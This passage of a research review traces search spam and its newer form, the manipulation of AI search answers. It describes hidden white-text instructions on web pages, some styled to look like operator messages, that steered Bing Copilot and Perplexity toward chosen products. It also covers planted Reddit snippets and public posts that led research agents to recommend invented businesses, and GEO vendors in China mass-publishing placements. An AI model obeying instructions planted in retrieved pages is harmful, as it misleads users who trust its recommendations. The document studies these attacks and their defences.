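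Most of what a spammer needed was cheap. Domain names cost less than a dollar in bulk, and a thousand infected computers cost between 5 and 200 dollars, depending on where they were. But a new merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks of paperwork. The researchers found no middleman who would open one in less than five days, and middlemen withheld part of the shop's money in case of trouble. There are thousands of banks, but few will knowingly take such clients. Only Visa and Mastercard reached enough Western customers.

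The researchers therefore proposed that card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. Spammers usually move faster than the people trying to stop them, but in a passage that Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?* quotes, the researchers argue that a few test purchases could keep a blacklist of those banks up to date faster than sellers could find new ones.

The evidence comes from email spam, but search spammers also seem to have relied on a few payment processors. When Wang and colleagues bought goods from 16 fake-luxury shops, three banks processed the payments, two in China and one in Korea. The 21 payment sites in the drug study also suggest this reliance. Both samples are small, and neither team tested what would happen if the banks stopped processing the payments.

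The Norwegian parent of a Latvian bank then confirmed that it had dropped the customer in question. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported this, but warned that spammers tend to recover. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after their study and found that many programmes still used the same bank while many others had switched, which suggests that a bank could be replaced, but not quickly.

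*Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, examines the idea of undermining the trade through payment networks. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the research involved hundreds of test purchases over two years, and that brand owners may already have had better tools against the trade than any new law would provide. A brand owner orders something from a shop to find out which merchant account takes the money, then complains to Visa or Mastercard. Rogue payment firms responded by screening out suspected test buyers and sharing blacklists of them (McCoy, 2016). This screening also cut into profits, because it cost money and probably turned away some real customers.

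### A lawful trade and its temptations

A lawful business grew alongside the illicit one. SEO agencies charged companies to improve their rankings, and search engines published guidelines on how to do it. Google's starter guide for site owners, for instance, recommends accurate page titles and descriptions. But as Wang and colleagues point out, such improvements don't change the links between sites and aren't enough to win much traffic for popular queries. An agency that had promised a client first place for a popular product therefore had a motive to buy links, and brokers sold them.

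Practitioners also competed in public SEO contests. The organiser picks a phrase, often a nonsensical one that no page ranks for yet, and the winner is whoever ranks first for it on a set date. German webmasters started the first recorded contest in November 2002. In 2004 the blogger Anil Dash won the best-known English-language one, for "nigritude ultramarine", after asking readers to link to his page. Contests spread new techniques and a great deal of link spam. In 2019 the website builder Wix paid 25,000 dollars to the winner of one, and Google's John Mueller advised people to ignore such contests.

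The best-known respectable company caught benefiting from paid links was the American department store chain J.C. Penney. Over the Christmas season of 2010 it ranked first on Google for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". The New York Times asked an SEO expert to find out why. The expert found 2,015 pages, many on sites unrelated to clothes, where phrases like "evening dresses" linked to Penney's dress page. After the newspaper presented its findings in February 2011, Google manually lowered Penney's rankings. Penney fell from first to 71st for "Samsonite carry on luggage" within two hours. The company said it hadn't authorised the links, and dismissed its SEO agency. Its rankings had recovered about three months later.

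Demotion deters established companies much more than fake-handbag shops, because a shop can start again under a new name the next day, while Penney had to wait out the penalty. But the penalty came after the most profitable shopping season of the year, and Penney kept whatever the links had earned it by then.

### Making a rival look like a spammer

A search engine can't tell from a link who paid for it. If it punishes sites for bought links, a competitor can buy links to a site to get it punished, a tactic known as negative SEO. The danger grew with Google's Penguin update in 2012. That October, Google introduced a tool that lets site owners ask it to ignore particular links, so the victim of an attack had to find and list them.

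In 2016 Google changed Penguin to discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site, so a saboteur now gains little by pointing bad links at a rival's site. The change also removed much of the risk for a company that buys links for itself, which now usually loses only what it paid for them. Google still demotes some sites by hand, so some risk for buyers and some opportunity for sabotage remain. Nobody seems to have measured reliably how often such sabotage succeeds.

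### Which effects lasted?

| Intervention | Effect on revenue, lifetime or cost | Response | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's February 2011 update | Slightly lower revenue, as redirects lost 2.3 points | Attackers found a way around it | Two to three months |
| Demotion of the KEY campaign | Orders slowed, then shops stopped processing them | Unknown | Apparently final for the shops tested |
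| Faster removal of hacked sites | Median lifetime fell from about 30 to 15 days | Attackers hacked more sites | Lifetimes stayed shorter, but spam grew until late 2012 |
| Seizure of a shop's address | Ended the shop's life after seven to ten weeks | New address, often prepared in advance | Usually one to two weeks |
| Complaints to card networks | Higher costs, and lost sales until a new bank is found | New banks, screening of test buyers | Years of added cost, but no measured fall in search spam |
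| Demotion of J.C. Penney | Lower revenue from search | The company dismissed its agency | About three months |

The studies cover different goods and years, so the table can't show which intervention was the best value. But effects faded fastest when interventions targeted things that spammers could replace for a few dollars, such as a web address. Merchant accounts took longer to replace, and the shops couldn't do without them. KEY is the only case where pressure on rankings seems to have closed shops, and nearly all of that campaign's search results disappeared at about the same time. Drawing on four years of data, Leontiadis and colleagues similarly recommend that hosting companies take down traffic brokers while search engines remove the spam results, because attackers had adapted each time one defender acted alone.

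## How can a web page change an AI system's answer?

The pharmacies and handbag shops earned nothing until a searcher clicked on one of their results. A generative engine reads the results itself and gives the user a finished answer, so a seller who wants customers from it has to appear in that answer.

### From a question to an answer

In *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied ten generative engines and found steps beyond the basic sequence of queries, retrieval and a written answer. An engine first decides whether to search the web. If it does, it usually rewords the question, and after retrieving pages, it often reorders them by its own criteria.

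Suppose somebody asks Co-STORM, an open-source system that writes research reports, for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin. The system searches Google and gets a list of pages, each with a snippet of about 25 words. It joins the snippets, keeps at most 1,000 words at a time and puts them into the model's context, which is all the text the model can take into account when it writes. In one run, the report recommended Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo, and its sources included a Reddit thread.

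Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, then added a sentence of about a dozen words to the snippet from that thread, praising a restaurant that doesn't exist. The new report called the restaurant highly recommended and cited the thread. For this to happen, the search had to return the thread and the model had to use the added sentence. In these experiments no report named an invented business or product unless the search had returned the altered text, so the success rate is a simple product:

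share of reports that name it = share of runs in which the search returns the text × share of those runs in which the report names it

Across all the questions tried on Co-STORM, this came to 31 percent (0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307). Many experiments skip retrieval by sending the engine straight to the page, so their success rates are usually higher than a real manipulator could expect.

### Text that the model obeys

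In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) tested how a page affects the answer once it is in the context, using live products, mainly Microsoft's Bing Copilot and the search engine Perplexity. They published 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news on their own web domain and told the engines to look there. Some pages contained an instruction in tiny white letters to recommend only the product on that page.

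Without hidden text, Bing recommended both of two similar cameras every time. When one of them had the hidden instruction, Bing recommended it 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing was already recommending both cameras every time, so the instruction worked by making it recommend the other one less often. Hidden text also offset the disadvantage of an unknown brand. In competition with brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the invented cameras 34 percent of the time without hidden text and 59 percent with it, about as often as the real ones.

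A model can mistake text on a web page for the operator's rules because only labels and training separate the two, and outsiders can imitate the labels. Nestaas and colleagues formatted some of their hidden instructions to look like the end of the search results followed by a message from the operator.

In some cases, a page could change the answer without an instruction, just by greeting the engine by name and praising the product. Text also worked better when it repeated the user's words. If the user asked for the best camera and the page called its product the best camera to buy, that product was the only one in the answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent or less otherwise. Such claims are hard to defend against because a filter that removed every command from a page would leave them in place, and matching the customer's words is ordinary SEO advice.

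The hidden text didn't have to be on the page it promoted. The researchers got Bing to cite one invented newspaper and no others by putting instructions on a different site's page. This worked at most 25 percent of the time, but in 80 percent of the successes Bing didn't mention the page with the instructions, so a user would have had trouble tracing the cause. It worked best when that page came last in the model's context, whereas a spammer on an ordinary search engine wants to come first.

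Real users don't ask for products from a manipulator's own website, so the researchers also tested a query that didn't specify a website. They put a false claim in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked well for the laboratory's name, and asked about the laboratory. Three models used through Perplexity repeated the claim in all 23 runs in which they read the page. Bing repeated the gist in all five of its runs.

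Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began to build more protection. Newer models have since replaced all the ones in these tests, so the figures are out of date, but newer products still respond to wording and position. When Kong and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same six product pages in two opposite orders, the most effectively rewritten version came first for 74 percent of brands in one order and 94 percent in the other. Their pages contained no hidden commands, so the experiment didn't test whether those still work.

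### What if every seller does it?

Nestaas and colleagues also let four products compete and varied how many of them used hidden text. A seller without hidden text always did better by adding it. But as more sellers added it, each product got fewer recommendations than if nobody had started, and the model Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had cheated.

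Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, turns the dilemma into a mathematical model with two sellers. In an invented example, they share a market worth 1,000 dollars a week. Manipulation costs 20 dollars a week and works half the time. If it works for only one seller, that seller takes the whole market. If it works for both, the answers become so bad that customers leave, and the two share just 400 dollars. Their average weekly profits are:

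| | B refrains | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | A earns $500, B earns $500 | A earns $250, B earns $730 |
| **A manipulates** | A earns $730, B earns $250 | A earns $405, B earns $405 |

If B refrains, A earns 730 dollars by manipulating and 500 by refraining. If B manipulates, A earns 405 dollars by manipulating and 250 by refraining. In a single week, both will therefore manipulate, and each will earn 95 dollars less than if both had refrained.

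Sellers who meet every week have more to lose. Suppose that each refrains until the other manipulates, and from then on manipulates forever. The one who starts gains 230 dollars in the first week and loses 95 dollars in every later week. Let δ be the value today of a dollar earned next week. Hu shows that both sellers refrain if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q)

where T is the profit from manipulating alone, R the profit when both refrain and Q the profit when both manipulate. Here the threshold is (730 − 500)/(730 − 405) = 0.71. An established camera maker values next week's dollar at far more than 71 cents and would refrain. A shop that has a one-in-three chance of closing each week would not, because it may never see the later losses. The fake-handbag shops, which moved to new addresses every few weeks, were closer to this second kind of business.

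Raising the cost of manipulation always lowers the threshold of δ above which sellers refrain. At 100 dollars a week instead of 20, it falls to 0.46, so more sellers refrain. But making manipulation less reliable can encourage it. If manipulation always worked, the threshold would be 0.60, because retaliation would be certain to ruin the market for both sellers. A defence that halves the success rate makes retaliation milder and raises the threshold to 0.71, so sellers whose δ lies between these two values would start to manipulate. In this example, the defence would have to cut the success rate to about 11 percent before it deterred more sellers than no defence at all. Hu also finds "futile" defences, which cap the success rate above the level a manipulator would choose.

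All of this is theory, and the backfiring depends on sellers who notice every manipulation and never forgive it. Hidden text is hard to notice, and Hu acknowledges that real sellers see only rankings, citations and visitor numbers, which would make restraint harder to maintain. The conclusion about costs is more robust because it assumes only that a manipulator subtracts costs from revenue. Those costs are currently low. Hu cites experiments that used between about $15 and $450 of computing.

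### Old spam rarely gets in

In the camera tests and in Hu's model, the AI model is already given the manipulator's page. Chen and colleagues tested whether ordinary search spam reaches AI models. They searched Google for 11,800 illicit or popular terms and selected 1,000 spam pages from the top 50 results. These pages covered five techniques, including cloaking, keyword stuffing and link farms. The researchers then ran the same search terms three times each on nine generative engines. Four were commercial products (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and the smaller Komo), accessed through their developer interfaces, and five were open-source systems that the researchers ran themselves.

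The engines kept the spam page out of their final references in 99.78 percent of cases. Keyword stuffing never worked. The most successful technique, mixing copied legitimate text with illicit advertising, succeeded less than half a percent of the time.

These numbers probably exaggerate how well the engines recognise spam. Every page in the sample had already got into Google's results for one particular search term, and nearly all failed at retrieval. When the researchers entered the engines' rewritten queries into Google, 98 percent no longer brought up the spam page, because the spammers had targeted the exact wording of the original term. ChatGPT didn't search at all for 76 percent of the terms, mostly because it treated a bare search term as a statement. Neither behaviour would stop a spammer who learned to predict the new queries.

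Chen and colleagues also tested this by building 450 websites for similar invented products, 50 for each of nine designs, and asking the engines to recommend products from the same domain. On Perplexity, sites stuffed with likely rewritten queries made up 20 percent of the sites retrieved, compared with 7 percent for plain ones. Halving the length of the paragraphs was even simpler and did better on most engines. Sites with shorter paragraphs made up 41 percent of those in Komo's answers, compared with 2 percent for plain ones, but the percentages suggest that Komo recommended only about 40 sites in total, so the exact figures mean little. The ChatGPT and Gemini models refused to open the sites.

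Engines also tend to prefer well-known websites. Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative domains was nearly 50 percent higher than Google's. A stranger's new site therefore has little chance of competing, but many well-known websites let anybody write on them. Stray injections are also unlikely to be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, found in laboratory tests on standard document collections that ordinary questions never brought up injected text unless somebody had tailored it for retrieval.

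### Thirteen words on a busy thread

Zhang and colleagues looked for public pages that AI systems already retrieve. They studied deep-research agents, which break a question into parts, run many searches and write a long report. They put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The questions fell into 11 clusters on topics such as cancelling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software, investing in cryptocurrency and finding brunch. Questions in the same cluster differed in wording, tone or details such as the city.

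Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages the agents retrieved were user-generated content, and more than half of those were on Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a public page that appeared for two or more questions, and OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions about products. Because the same pages appear for different questions, a manipulator can find them by running related searches, without knowing what a future user will ask.

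The researchers simulated the attack and posted nothing on the web. For each agent and cluster, they chose the public page that had come up most often. Their software sat between the agent and the search engine and changed the results only when a search returned that page, adding about 13 words to the page's snippet in praise of something invented.

| Agent | Runs in which the search returned the altered text | Reports that named the invention, out of those runs | Reports that named the invention, out of all runs |
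|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The study's headline range of 38 to 51 percent covers only runs in which the altered text reached the agent. These figures are the rates at which reports named the invention, although the abstract calls them citation rates. Over all runs, the range was 22 to 37 percent with one altered page and 33 to 46 percent with three.

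A real manipulator could match these numbers only if the comment survived the forum's moderators until a search engine indexed it, and the search engine then used its words in the snippet. The simulation assumes both. The researchers also picked topics where people value advice from forums and where manipulation could pay, so the rates don't apply to questions in general.

A second simulation gave the agents whole Reddit threads instead of snippets, with about 130 planted words at the end of three of them. When agents retrieved these words, they made up at most 4 percent of the retrieved text, yet 30 to 53 percent of the resulting reports named the invention. Across all runs, 18 to 31 percent of reports did. The end of a thread is a poor position, but a manipulator could use fake accounts to vote the comment up.

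Success also depended on the topic. When the altered text reached an agent, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30 percent. The researchers suspect that an unknown cryptocurrency is less plausible to the model. Questions about weight-loss supplements rarely brought up the same public page twice, so no page was worth altering.

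After a draft of the study became public, moderators of a supplements forum said that manipulators were already targeting them. The researchers then simulated an attack on 460 questions from people considering poorly tested supplements. Co-STORM's searches returned the planted text for 22 percent of the questions, and its reports recommended a nonexistent compound for 10 percent. That rate is lower than in the main test, but bad advice about supplements can do more harm than bad advice about where to have brunch.

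For commercial agents, the evidence is indirect. Zhang and colleagues could see which pages Gemini Deep Research and OpenAI Deep Research cited, but they couldn't intercept the agents' searches, and they considered it unethical to publish false text to test the agents. Of Gemini's 5,157 citations, 12 percent were to user-generated content, and 102 of these pages recurred within a cluster. OpenAI's agent cited such content in only 3 of 748 citations. Either it rarely retrieves these pages or it retrieves them but avoids citing them. In the second case, planted text could still influence its reports.

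### Why planted text is hard to filter

The simplest defence is to ignore public pages. Zhang and colleagues blocked Co-STORM from using eight large platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, which stops the attack from working through those sites. The agent didn't look for replacements, so it used about 10 pages per question instead of 12 or 13. Its average quality score, which another model assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

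The researchers nevertheless conclude that blocking degrades the reports, arguing that the score mostly measures how well the model writes and barely reflects the loss of first-hand experience. Their argument is plausible for a question such as how to cancel a subscription, where other customers may know more than any official page, but their own results don't show much damage. A more practical objection to blocking is that manipulators could move to a forum that isn't on the list.

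Another approach is to examine each snippet before the model reads it. A standard test measures perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. It can catch planted text that a computer has optimised into gibberish. But the 13-word advertisements were slightly less surprising than real forum posts, so a filter for surprising text would be more likely to discard the genuine posts. Reversing the test wouldn't help much. Given one altered and one genuine snippet, the best of three such measures would pick out the altered one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

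An agent could also ask a language model to judge each snippet. Checking only user-generated content would increase the agent's model calls by 7 to 11 percent, and checking everything would increase them by 33 to 61 percent. Zhang and colleagues give these increases but not how many planted snippets the check would catch, so they leave this defence untested. The check would also have to avoid flagging the many honest posts that recommend a brand, as would filters trained specifically on manipulated text.

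Finally, the researchers checked whether a manipulated report looks unusual. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, reports with and without the planted text scored between 0.86 and 0.89 for the same question. Clean reports on different questions in the same cluster scored 0.72 to 0.80. This comparison makes the attack look a little stealthier than it is, since reports on the same question should be similar anyway. But the added recommendation changes little else in a report, and a real defender wouldn't have a clean copy for comparison.

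### A concept that didn't exist

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) tested live products with text on the public web. The researchers first asked ten AI search products 120 questions to see which sites each one cited. The 20 most-cited sites received between 21 and 71 percent of citations, depending on the product. The researchers then tried to publish on 22 platforms connected with frequently cited sites. Opening an account and posting were fairly easy on 15 of them, and 18 of the 22 published a post within minutes or had no visible review.

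Next they invented a concept that had never appeared on the web and posted articles about it on platforms that the products often cited. They included distinctive names, phrases and numbers so that they could recognise their material later. Within seven days, eight of the ten products had cited the articles, the quickest after about a day and the slowest after more than five. In the most successful combination of product and platform, up to 66 percent of later answers repeated one of the distinctive details.

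The platform mattered more than the amount of text. In five comparisons on topics with little competition, articles on favoured platforms appeared in answers earlier than articles on other platforms. The best result on a less favoured platform came only after 20 posts. The researchers also published 40 posts on their own WordPress site, and no product cited it within a week, so a link farm would work as poorly here as it did under TrustRank.

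Liu and colleagues don't claim that ordinary posts can reliably change any answer or recommendation the publisher chooses. Their invented concept was close to the easiest possible target, because no other page competed to explain it. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four tools for the English-language web cited the concept but that attempts with the other topics mostly failed. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who did succeed against real competition, getting ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over real products, but one success doesn't show how many attempts fail.

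A manipulator can also avoid competition by inventing a subject that no other page covers. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) considers someone who spreads a made-up term so that people ask a chatbot about it and find only the manipulator's definition. Another of its tests uses an invented claim about a real event, for example that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. Few people will ever ask about that, but a narrow question can still be worth a lot of money. The FBI says that an Oregon man used manipulated AI answers on Google to pose as a professional football player, and that he and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of women (Harrison Dupré, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, 2026).

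## Is there a market for places in AI answers?

Companies in China and the West already pay for places in AI answers, and vendors compete to arrange them. Vendors can reliably get an article onto a website, but it is much harder for researchers and clients to tell whether the article changes what an assistant recommends.

### A wristband with a black-hole battery

China Central Television showed the trade to a mass audience on March 15, 2026, in its annual consumer rights broadcast. According to 环球网's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*, which carries the text of the report, an industry insider made up a fitness wristband called Apollo-9 and bought a GEO program on a shopping site. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles and posted two of them through accounts the insider had set up. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9, and the answer included praise for the wristband's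 "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level" battery life.

The insider then published 11 articles over three days: eight fake expert reviews, two rankings and a user review. When the insider asked for a good health wristband, two models put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists. The first answer was easy to get because no other page mentioned the product. The second is better evidence because real wristbands compete for that recommendation. However, the reporters didn't say how many other models the insider had tried.

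They also interviewed vendors. One claimed to have served more than 200 clients in a year and to be able to get a client into the top three on any platform, but said this required constant publishing because the models' algorithms changed every week. The operator of the GEO program said that every merchant wants the others to stop poisoning AI answers but keeps doing it too. Hu describes this dilemma mathematically.

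The operator added that a client who can't reach the top can still smear a rival. In search, a saboteur had to get Google to penalize the rival's site, but with AI answers it may be enough to publish bad reviews where an assistant will find them.

### What vendors sell, and for how much

In *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, the Chinese business writer 古 (2026) sorts the services into three groups. Some vendors monitor how often assistants mention a brand, others improve a company's website, press releases and encyclopedia entries, and a third group mass-produces invented rankings, reviews and expert endorsements. *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) also treats controlling a client's reputation as a distinct type of service.

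Some clients of that last service are listed companies. In Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), a GEO executive describes meetings between companies, their publicity firms and vendors before earnings announcements. The vendor checks what answers investors currently get from assistants, writes articles that give the company's preferred story and spreads them across sites that the assistants draw on. Vendors guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of investors who ask an assistant about the earnings will see the company's version.

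Prices vary enormously:

| What the client buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One article on a website | A few dozen yuan (roughly $3 to $14) | Program operator in the broadcast |
| A package for a small business | 9.9 yuan ($1.40) to several thousand | 古 |
| A mention in answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant | Several thousand to over 10,000 yuan ($1,400) | KrASIA |
| Influence over answers about a company's earnings | About 50,000 yuan ($7,000) a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 a month | Caixin Global |
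| A Western agency's services | $10,000 to over $50,000 a month | Moraru |

The DeepSeek price comes from KrASIA's *GEO or gimmick*. *GEO Services Cost* (Moraru, 2026), on a public relations trade site, gives the Western price and lists tracking software at 29 to more than 1,000 dollars. These prices are not evidence that clients who pay more get better results.

*一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), describes how vendors prove they have delivered. Before starting work, the vendor asks the assistants a question the client's customers might ask, and the brand doesn't appear in the answers. After publishing the articles, the vendor asks again. If the brand now appears with the expected description, the vendor considers the job basically done.

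*Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic version at Western companies such as Profound, AirOps and Goodie. These companies repeatedly put many questions to live products and report how often and how prominently each brand appears and which pages the answers cite. They then use those reports to decide what to publish next and where. Investors put 55 million dollars into Profound alone in two funding rounds in 2025.

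Before-and-after screenshots prove very little, because assistants give different answers to the same question. Suppose an assistant names a brand in one answer out of five without a vendor's help. A vendor who asks once at the start has an 80 percent chance of getting an answer without the brand. If the vendor then does nothing and later asks ten times, the chance that at least one answer names the brand is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The client sees that answer and pays. With SEO, an agency's client could at least look up the site's rank and count its visitors.

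Some clients have noticed that they got nothing for their money. 古 describes a removal company that paid a vendor several thousand yuan, then spent almost a month opening accounts and posting articles on the vendor's instructions. The company didn't appear in any AI answer and had trouble getting a refund. A logistics company founded in 2024 discovered that its vendor's articles falsely described it as celebrating its tenth anniversary.

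Other vendors offer to charge by results. 今日热点网's *2026 国内高口碑 GEO 服务商* (2026), a promotional article for the Beijing vendor PureblueAI, advertises live dashboards and fees that depend on how often assistants recommend the client and put it in the top three. Pharmacy spammers earned commissions on sales, so a trick that sold no pills earned them nothing, but a GEO vendor can make a living from mentions that sell nothing, or from screenshots. The growth of the trade is therefore weak evidence that it works.

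### From two articles to 1,985 accounts

Tang and colleagues got a more independent view by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial vendor. The vendor published them through one account on Bilibili, a video platform that also carries articles, and another on the news platform 360kuai. These are the only placements in the study known to be paid for, and the researchers inferred everything else from these two accounts.

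Their software read the accounts' other articles, picked out the names of the companies they promoted, and searched for those names on Bilibili, 360kuai and Baijiahao, a self-publishing platform owned by the search company Baidu. Ordinary people rarely write about the same obscure brand on several accounts on the same day, so a cluster of these posts suggests coordination.

An account counted as part of the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and did at least one of three things:

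- It promoted two or more clients.
- It used nearly the same title for a client as another account did.
- It posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

The software searched many of the new accounts for more client names and repeated the process until it found few new accounts, ending with 3,755. The researchers collected the articles from 2,016 of these accounts, excluded 31 genuine news outlets and analysed the remaining 1,985, which had published 466,357 articles that the researchers classify as placements.

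Both numbers are rough. Only 11 percent of the placements have an identified client's name in the title, and software classified the rest by their wording or the account's history. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with the classification for 89 percent of them. The rule for accounts is also loose, since an honest freelance writer with two clients would satisfy it. In a check of 72 Bilibili accounts, it accepted 60 of the 65 that belonged to the network, but also 5 of the 7 that didn't. Seven accounts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the network may include several unrelated vendors and some bystanders.

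On the other hand, the search missed some accounts. Tang and colleagues estimate that it found about two thirds of the Bilibili accounts that searching for client names could have reached. The total could therefore be too high or too low, but no plausible error would reduce hundreds of thousands of placements to a handful.

### Cat food, liver pills and nine followers

Excluding nationally known brands, 96 percent of placements promoted ordinary goods and services. Consumer goods such as cat food, dehumidifiers and bicycles made up 36 percent, health products 17 percent, financial services 14 percent, and beauty and education 13 percent each. In most earlier measurements of search spam in China, ordinary commerce was about a fifth of the total or less, and gambling, sex and fake certificates dominated.

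Part of this difference comes from where researchers looked. Wang and colleagues searched for luxury brands and found counterfeits, while Bevendorff and colleagues searched for product reviews and found ordinary commerce. But there's also good reason to expect a real difference, since a pet-food company won't hack a university's web server to sell cat food but may well pay for an article. Ordinary goods can still do harm, and the network also promoted liver pills, private hospitals, consumer loans and stock tips.

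The accounts mix placements with reposted news to look like real outlets. On Bilibili, the median network account has 9 followers, compared with 913 for the genuine news outlets the researchers found there, so the articles only make sense if they are written for search engines or AI assistants. Human readers may matter more on Baijiahao, where the median network account has thousands of followers.

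The network's main group of Bilibili accounts (excluding those that mostly carry press releases from car makers) published 2.8 times as many placements in 2025 as in 2024. Most of the growth came from new accounts. The number of active accounts rose from 349 to 850, while the average account went from 54 placements a year to 62. Of the accounts that joined in 2025, 56 percent published no placement in the 60 days before the October 2026 snapshot. Attackers who promoted pharmacies also kept replacing the sites they hacked, but those sites typically lasted weeks, while these accounts seem to last a season or two. It isn't clear whether the platforms closed the accounts or the vendors stopped using them.

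The accounts have also shifted toward listicles, articles that rank the products in a category, here with the client at the top. Listicles rose from 16 percent of the same group's placements in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025. Their titles resemble the questions shoppers ask. Chinese assistants were adding web search during this period, which fits the idea that vendors were writing for the assistants, though the titles almost never mention AI.

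In one long campaign, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming a bicycle maker between June 2024 and September 2026. Many of them described a supposedly traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle brands, with the client as king. The price the company paid is not public. At 50 yuan an article, the campaign would have cost about 59,000 yuan, or 8,300 dollars. If the company makes 500 yuan on each bicycle, it would break even with roughly one extra sale a week over that period. At such prices, a client can reasonably try GEO without much evidence that it works.

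### How often do placements reach the answers?

In October 2026 Tang and colleagues put ten questions to nine AI assistants, usually three times each. Nine of the questions were shoppers' questions that the network's articles try to answer, such as which road-bike brands are best. The assistants cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve, and the network's share of these depends on what counts as a network page.

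| Pages that count | All nine assistants | Baidu's Wenxin | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages by a network account | 4.5% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Also pages elsewhere that match a network article's title or an account's name | 7.2% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| Also any page that names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% | 5% |

The 20 percent figure is an upper limit because it includes independent reviews that name the client. The researchers also chose questions that the network targets, so even the lowest figure can't be generalized to all AI answers. They tested ChatGPT and Gemini through developer interfaces with models that were already old, so current versions may behave differently.

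Still, the placements do far better than the old-fashioned spam that Chen and colleagues tested, which almost never got into the references, probably because of the platforms they use. Wenxin took 27 percent of its citations from Baijiahao, which belongs to the same company, and the placements benefit from Baijiahao's standing although no editor has reviewed them. Other assistants mostly found copies of the articles on news portals and similar sites. Relying on a trusted site's standing worked earlier for pharmacies that hid behind university addresses and for businesses that rented space on publishers' sites, but an account on a self-publishing platform costs much less than either method.

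A second test covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. The researchers asked eight assistants one question about each client's category and compared the client with a brand that leads the category. The answers named the client in 52 percent of cases and the leader in 68 percent. Most of the clients are not household names, so a gap that small would be a good result for them, but with only 14 questions it is very uncertain. The researchers' range runs from 37 percentage points behind the leader to 7 points ahead.

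More importantly, nobody knows how often the answers would have named these clients without the placements. Some also get genuine press coverage, and a company that can pay for a long campaign may be better known to begin with. If placements caused the mentions, one might expect answers to name clients with more placements more often, but Tang and colleagues found no such relationship. In a separate test, they sorted 40 clients into four groups by number of placements. From the group with the fewest placements to the group with the most, the answers named the client in 37, 38, 17 and 43 percent of cases.

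Placements may still be useful. One well-placed article may be enough to get a brand into an answer, in which case more articles add nothing. The category seems to matter much more than the number of articles. In five categories, including exam preparation, the client appeared in at least 79 percent of answers. In four others, including cat food and air conditioners, it appeared in at most 17 percent, and the researchers can't explain why.

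The pages an answer cites give a stronger hint. In the first test, answers named the client 59 percent of the time when at least one cited page named it, and 15 percent of the time when none did. But a popular brand would tend to appear in both the pages and the answers even if it had never paid anyone. Laboratory experiments have shown that planted text can cause a mention. To learn how often paid campaigns cause one, a researcher would have to invent many similar brands, buy placements for a random half of them and ask AI systems about them all.

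The bicycle campaign had mixed results. Wenxin repeated the story of the king and the four queens in two of its three answers. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, named an established rival as the king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

Placements also often failed to hide bad news. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending it. This casts some doubt on the guarantees that Caixin Global describes, although a public penalty is probably harder to hide than poor quarterly results.

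The network's clients include GEO vendors. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promotes.

### After the broadcast

The March broadcast used ranked lists as its example of manipulation, and they then became less common. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, titles that promise a ranking fell from 50 percent of placements in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026, while titles that pose a shopper's question rose from 14 to 22 percent. Some of the fall may have come before the broadcast, since the comparison starts three months earlier. The number of accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall.

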